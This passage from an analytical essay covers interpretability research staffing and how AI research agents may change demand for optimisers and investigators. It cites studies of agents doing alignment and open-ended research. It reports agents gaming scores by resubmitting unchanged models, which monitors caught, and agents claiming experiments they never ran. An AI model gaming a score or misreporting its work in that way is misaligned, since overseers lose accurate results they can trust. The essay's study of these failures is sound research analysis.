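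Other specialists have reached different conclusions about the best strategy. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that complete understanding is still worth pursuing, and points to progress in finding simple and accurate descriptions of the circuits inside networks. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each camp has only part of the answer. Gao and Nanda both work at rich companies that can hire from the same small group of specialists, and they disagree mainly about what the research can achieve, so a difference in available staff is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

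There are no good figures for how many researchers work on explaining neural networks and how many work on improving their performance. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. Its list of people connected with the approach includes Dario Amodei, who runs a company, and the philosopher David Chalmers, so the category is loosely defined. A single estimate also can't show whether the approach grew faster than competing ones.

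### Timaeus

Timaeus, a non-profit, better supports the idea that a new agenda has to wait for the right person. Its founders, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, explained its work in *Embryology of AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. They study how a network changes during training, using singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe invented. Murfet was a professor of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes formed by the solutions of polynomial equations. He gave up a tenured post to work at Timaeus full-time.

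A network with two weights shows why geometry is relevant. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always 0. The loss is therefore zero whenever a or b is 0. On a graph of a against b, these zero-loss settings form two lines that cross at the origin. The crossing is an example of a singularity. Moving along either line changes the network's weights but not its loss.

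Timaeus uses the local learning coefficient to measure how freely a network's weights can vary without raising the loss much. Suppose a single weight w has its best value at 0. If the loss is w², keeping it below 0.0001 means keeping w within 0.01 of zero. If the loss is w⁴, w can be anywhere within 0.1. When the limit on the loss is made 10,000 times smaller, the permitted range shrinks 100-fold for w² but only 10-fold for w⁴. Since 100 is 10,000 to the power ½ and 10 is 10,000 to the power ¼, the learning coefficients are ½ and ¼. A lower coefficient means that more settings work almost equally well, so the network is simpler in this sense. If the coefficient changes during training while the loss stays level, the network may have reorganised itself.

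The founders hope that training consists of far fewer such changes than a network has weights, which would make it easier to explain. Murfet says clear stages appear in small networks, but nobody expects hundreds of obvious steps in a large one. The team has used its methods on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Murfet says he joined the field out of intellectual interest. He was already following deep learning when he found that Watanabe had made a deep part of algebraic geometry central to statistics, and existing theories of deep learning seemed unsatisfactory to him. He became interested in AI safety a few years later. He likes the work on autoencoders but thinks it lacks a mathematical foundation that connects it to how networks behave in new situations. When he raised this with Olah, Olah replied that further training probably reuses the circuits a model already has. Murfet accepts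 that experiments support this, but doubts that experiments alone can provide the assurance that safety may need.

Simon and colleagues cite a 2009 book by Watanabe and trace developmental interpretability, the programme that Timaeus pursues, to 2023. Watanabe's theory had been available for about 14 years before anyone built a safety programme on it. Probably few people knew both algebraic geometry and deep learning, so a lack of suitable leaders may have caused some of the delay. But deep learning became important only in the 2010s, and money for AI safety arrived later still, so even an able geometer in 2010 would have had little reason to start such a programme and few ways to fund it.

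The shortage of specialists may also matter less as the programme grows. It took a geometer to see that the theory applied, but once somebody has written software that estimates the coefficient, good engineers can run it on larger models. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, suggests that scaling the method further will take more engineering and compute, and doesn't mention more mathematicians.

### Documented and plausible effects

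Researchers' skills influence what they study. The DeepMind team looks for problems that suit its skills, and Timaeus built its programme on mathematics that one of its founders had spent a career learning. But both groups already had researchers and chose work to suit them, whereas the fourth premise concerns work that doesn't happen because there are no researchers to do it. Such work leaves few records.

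The best evidence of a staff shortage comes from the MATS interviews, in which organisations with money to spend couldn't take on more juniors because they lacked supervisors. The shortage limits how much research they do. It probably also affects which research they do, because it will hold back programmes that need close supervision more than those in which juniors can check their own progress against a score. However, the interviews don't compare the two kinds of programme. Anthropic's interpretability team is a documented case of staff making a line of research possible, but the essential people in that case were engineers.

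Research programmes that measure progress with a score plausibly grow faster because more people can work on them, but money and company strategy also favour these programmes. There is less support for the claim that laboratories turn questions into metrics because they lack investigators. At DeepMind, experienced investigators adopted proxy tasks because they had found it easy to fool themselves without such tasks.

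Beliefs about which problems are tractable explain more of these cases than staffing does. They account for the change at DeepMind and the widespread loss of interest in deep learning theory, and they attracted Nanda and Murfet to the field. But these beliefs may depend partly on staff. A manager who has only seen inexperienced people attempt a question may conclude that nobody can answer it, when a good researcher might have changed the manager's mind.

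The fourth premise is therefore likely in its weak form, which is that a lack of senior investigators slows some explanatory research and pushes juniors towards projects with quick feedback. The strong form is unproven, because nothing in the public record shows a laboratory changing its mix of projects after gaining investigators while all else stayed the same. Laboratories could check this in their own records by comparing the projects they started in the year before and the year after a senior investigator arrived.

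## How AI research agents change the demand for both skills

An AI research agent is a language model that can write and run code, read the results and decide what to try next, sometimes working for days. AI companies already give agents part of the work of both optimisers and investigators, so the balance between the two skills could change faster than universities or fellowships can train people.

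A common argument predicts that agents will make optimisation skill cheap while investigative skill keeps its value. An agent that tries to lower a network's loss can measure within minutes whether a change worked, so it can try a hundred changes overnight and keep the best. Its developers can also use the same measurement as a reward when they train the agent. An explanation has no such score, and somebody has to read it and decide whether it is right. The argument makes four assumptions:

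1. Agents master tasks with a fast, automatic score before they master other tasks.
2. Optimisation has such a score, and investigation doesn't.
3. When agents do a task cheaply, employers need fewer people who are good at it.
4. Agents won't learn to investigate for some time.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction between "crisp" tasks, on which experts reliably agree whether an answer is right, and "fuzzy" tasks, on which they may not. Researchers who make models more capable can usually measure what they are aiming for. Alignment researchers can't put a possibly dangerous system in charge of something important to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results mean. The distinction doesn't exactly match the one between optimisers and investigators. Raising a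 model's score on an honesty test is crisp work, even though its purpose is safety, while deciding what the score shows is fuzzy.

### Agents that improve a score

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every model it releases. The model is given code that trains a small network and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

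Anthropic warns that the speedup factor depends heavily on how slow the original code was and doesn't translate into faster training in practice. It is fairer for comparing models with each other, because they all start from the same code. Anthropic doesn't report how far a researcher would get in a week, so the comparison with people is less complete.

Making training code faster is also a different goal from lowering the loss. If the checks work, the faster code produces a network about as good as the slow code did. Speeding up code mostly means keeping the processors busy, while lowering the loss takes some sense of how data and architecture affect learning. But a team can use the time it saves to train longer, which usually lowers the loss.

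Andrej Karpathy, whose GPT-2 code was the starting point of the NanoGPT speedrun, combined the two targets in a project called autoresearch. According to techntrek (2026), an agent may edit only the file that contains the training code, not the data preparation or the evaluation. Every training run lasts five minutes, so the agent can do about 12 an hour, or 100 overnight. It keeps the changes that lower the validation loss, according to Karpathy's announcement, which Garry's List reproduces. Faster code fits more training steps into the five minutes, but the agent keeps it only if the loss falls.

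Autoresearch measures the loss per byte of text because language models divide text into pieces of different lengths. One model might split a 1,000-byte text into 250 pieces with an average loss of 2.8 nats, and another might split it into 200 pieces with an average loss of 3.5 nats. Both have a total loss of 700 nats, or about 1.01 bits per byte, although the second has a higher loss per piece.

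An agent that keeps every apparent improvement will keep some useless changes. If it tried 100 changes that had no effect, chance differences in the loss would still produce a new best about four times. Repeating each apparent improvement with new random seeds would expose most of these false improvements, but would leave less time for new attempts.

An automated system has beaten the best human time on the speedrun by about two seconds. That gain is far smaller than a factor of 52, probably because people had already spent two years removing the obvious waste from the speedrun's code, and agents gain most on code that nobody has examined carefully before.

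In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

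A measurable goal isn't always enough for AI agents to match human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents could measure their progress and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best agent achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that the human technique had brought.

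Agents seem to master scored tasks first when many small changes add up, and to do much worse when the score depends on one new idea. Much of optimisation consists of making such small changes. In METR's breakdown of the speedrun records, shallow and moderate ideas accounted for most of the gain.

### Ten alignment failures

Agents can raise scores in safety research too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, trained a small language model for about 30 minutes, and sent the model to a separate program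 for scoring.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the program calculated what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks but none on a third therefore scored zero, less than one that closed 40 per cent on all three. The researchers rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

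For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods also did better than no treatment in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favored the agents, because the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a fairer test of who chooses the better research direction, agents that started from a researcher's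 idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

The experiment tests whether agents can improve a score and provides little evidence about whether they can explain why a method works. Each short paper had to give a reason why its method should work, and the agent couldn't change that reason after seeing the result. This is a good precaution, but the reason itself was never tested, so a method could win because of something the agent never mentioned. The methods also became more complicated as the agents went on, although the complicated ones had little or no advantage over simpler ones from the same stage. An investigator would have removed the components one at a time to find out which mattered.

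People had already done much of the investigator's work by deciding what would count as deception, finding benchmarks that measured it in different ways, and keeping one hidden. A company that discovers a new kind of failure has no benchmark for it, so such agents would have no score to improve.

The agents also needed monitoring for cheating. Monitors caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance.

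### Two unpublished research questions

The same model did much worse on open questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data receives data unlike its training examples. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

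The graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors.

The agents went wrong mostly in investigating their ideas. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when they saw no effect. Small experiments often miss real effects, as in the example with three networks per learning-rate schedule. In the project on tables, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector could exist. One of the human authors called this leap "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

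Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the human experts' objections, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have designed better experiments. They lacked the research taste to tell which objections were fatal.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and they disclose this. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. A repeat of the project on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

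Opus 4.8 did the work in both studies, so the contrast between them supports the assumption that agents master scored tasks first. But the standards also differed, since improving on an untreated model is much easier than writing a paper for a leading conference. Kirgis and colleagues also tested open-ended research more than explanation specifically, because a detector is something to build and a program can score its accuracy.

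### Agents that investigate

Some investigations can be scored automatically. Finding the cause of a crash is one example, because a quick test shows whether the crash returns. When an upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to find out why. Claude changed one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging option, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

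Auditing games also have a known answer, because someone planted the fault. Marks proposed using the games to compare tools, and developers could also generate thousands of them to train agents, rewarding correct diagnoses. It is less clear whether agents trained this way could explain faults that nobody planted, because those may leave fewer clues.

Anthropic has also tested judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in which the researcher took a wrong turn, for example while working out why a model did badly on a benchmark. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was given the rest of the session, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It judged the best model's proposal better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

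In these cases, the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In another 127 cases where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates held more widely, a model's next step would be better than a researcher's more than half the time only if less than about a third of the researcher's decisions were strong. The judge was also a Claude model, so it might favour suggestions from related models. Still, the rise of 13 points in five months is a reason to doubt that agents will stay poor at investigation for long.

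Results published since October 2026 are mixed. In the largest experiment, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks on alphaXiv, a website for research papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed each other's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication, although no one required them to.

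Two AI judges compared 202 of these studies with similar papers by people, without knowing which were which. The Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives their average marks out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims that match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
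| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

AI judges may overrate work that resembles their own, but the pattern fits the difference between the parts of research that people can write down and the parts they learn from a mentor. An agent can report uncertainty and list limitations without tiring, but it still has to find a question worth asking. According to the Russian report, the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, and people had to go through the studies to decide which results deserved attention.

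Research can also get good marks for rigour and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ*, a Vietnamese news article in Kiến Thức on the same experiment, reports that when reviewers checked serious criticisms by running code, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases.

Agents did worse on *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark of open scientific questions. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a news report, says that nine agents submitted 135 papers on questions from American national laboratories. None of the papers met all the experts' requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check. Several agents claimed to have run experiments that they hadn't. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had been honest about their failures, so honesty seems to vary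 a good deal with the model and the task.

Agents can also choose their own questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five runs in which an agent picked a question and completed a paper with no research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers at or near the standard of a conference workshop. That is weak evidence of taste, because the AI reviewers in the NeurIPS study mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that experts rejected outright. Changing a sentence or two in Fujimura's instructions also changed the topics of the questions, so a person still strongly influenced them.

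### What employers expect

The employers that MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years, and expected research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to matter more. Most of the technical organisations thought that Connectors, who create research agendas, would become more valuable within two years. The report's author told a reader that the AI companies still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace Iterators' skills in a few years. The companies were looking for Iterators with "extreme research taste", or for people who could be both Iterator and Connector.

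These forecasts divide the work differently from the argument about automatic scores. Iterators can be investigators or optimisers, so employers expect agents to take over running both kinds of experiment, while people keep choosing which ones to run. Under this forecast, an optimiser who decides which of ten architectures deserves a full-size test would keep her job, but a junior investigator who runs ablations that somebody else designed might not. The interviewees' record as forecasters is also unknown, since MATS hasn't checked how well its 2024 report held up.

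OpenAI reports a similar pattern among its own staff. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

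*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November agents could finish 46 per cent of OpenAI's two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. The agents were far better at watching training runs for trouble than at writing fast software, although the first is closer to an investigator's work. These results don't fit a simple split in which optimisation is easy for agents and investigation is hard.

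Agents that make optimisation easier may not reduce the number of jobs for optimisers, and there is little evidence so far that they will. If ten optimisers run 100 experiments a week and agents make each of them ten times as productive, a laboratory with only 100 useful experiments to run a week needs one optimiser, but a laboratory with 1,000 and enough processors still needs all ten. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though computing power had grown too. In June, two months after the 52-fold result, Anthropic was still advertising the same pay for pretraining engineers as for interpretability scientists.

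### More results than people can check

Agents may produce more results than people can judge, which would make investigators scarcer. Anthropic already has a similar problem with software. Its engineers merge eight times as much code a day as they did in 2024, and human review has become a bottleneck.

Research results may be harder to check than code. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents trained the same way are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose five studies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If all five depend on one flawed test, that chance could be 1 in 10. Someone has to notice that the studies share a test, and reading each one carefully on its own won't reveal this.

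However, agents also save investigators time. An investigator who spends four days a week running experiments and one day choosing and interpreting them could handle about three and a half times as much work if agents made the experiments ten times as fast. The shortage would get worse only if the number of results needing investigators' judgement grew by more than that. Agents can also do some of the checking, and running the code seems to catch many errors.

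If this outcome is under way, senior investigator posts should take longer to fill as laboratories use more agents, and senior investigators' pay should rise faster than that of senior optimisers. Laboratories would also find more of their errors only after other work depended on them. If the backlog of unchecked results shrank while the number of investigators did not grow, that would be evidence against this outcome.

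### Agents that learn to investigate

But agents might also learn to investigate networks, which would end the shortage without anyone training more people. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. It also argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which requires few great ideas. This argument is more convincing for improving networks than for explaining them, because a fix can work even if nobody knows why.

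The best evidence for this outcome would come from what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, using questions about why a network behaves as it does. Agents would have to produce explanations that specialists accept without knowing who wrote them, and that correctly predict the results of new interventions. Success on planted faults alone would be weaker evidence. *rTaste*, a test from October 2026, is meant to measure agents' early-stage research judgement. If agents' scores on such tests rose but their explanations of natural faults did not improve, they would only have learned to do well on the tests.

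### Juniors without practice

Juniors could also lose the work that prepares them to become investigators. They learn partly by running experiments that fail and finding out why, and employers expect to give this work to agents. In the earlier supervision example, halving the number of juniors would leave about 73 senior investigators after three years instead of 95.

Those who do get a place may learn less from it. Employers told MATS that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is poorly designed, while juniors often accept it uncritically. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now come to the sessions where colleagues help them with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Asking an agent instead saves everyone time, but a junior who does so may not hear a senior colleague explain how he would have looked for the problem. An Anthropic employee described each such request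 to an agent as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

Agents could also speed up learning. If agents cut a six-month project to two months, a junior researcher could test eighteen project choices in three years, up from six, and find out much sooner which were bad. Whether she learns from this probably depends on whether she chooses the projects herself and predicts the results before the agent reports them.

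Fellowships could test this with a small experiment. They could take people with the same number of years of experience, some who trained before agents became common and some who trained after, and ask both groups to find a planted fault in the same network without an agent. If the newer group did clearly worse, agents would be removing useful practice. If it did as well or better, losing the routine work wouldn't have mattered much.

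Of the three outcomes, a shortage of people who can judge results has the most support for the next few years, because agents already produce many results but still choose and weigh them badly. The shortage may be brief, since agents' judgement has improved quickly in Anthropic's tests. The loss of practice is mostly a forecast so far, but it would take the longest to repair. If an employer stops hiring juniors in 2027 because it expects agents to investigate, it won't find out until around 2032 whether it needed the senior researchers those juniors would have become.
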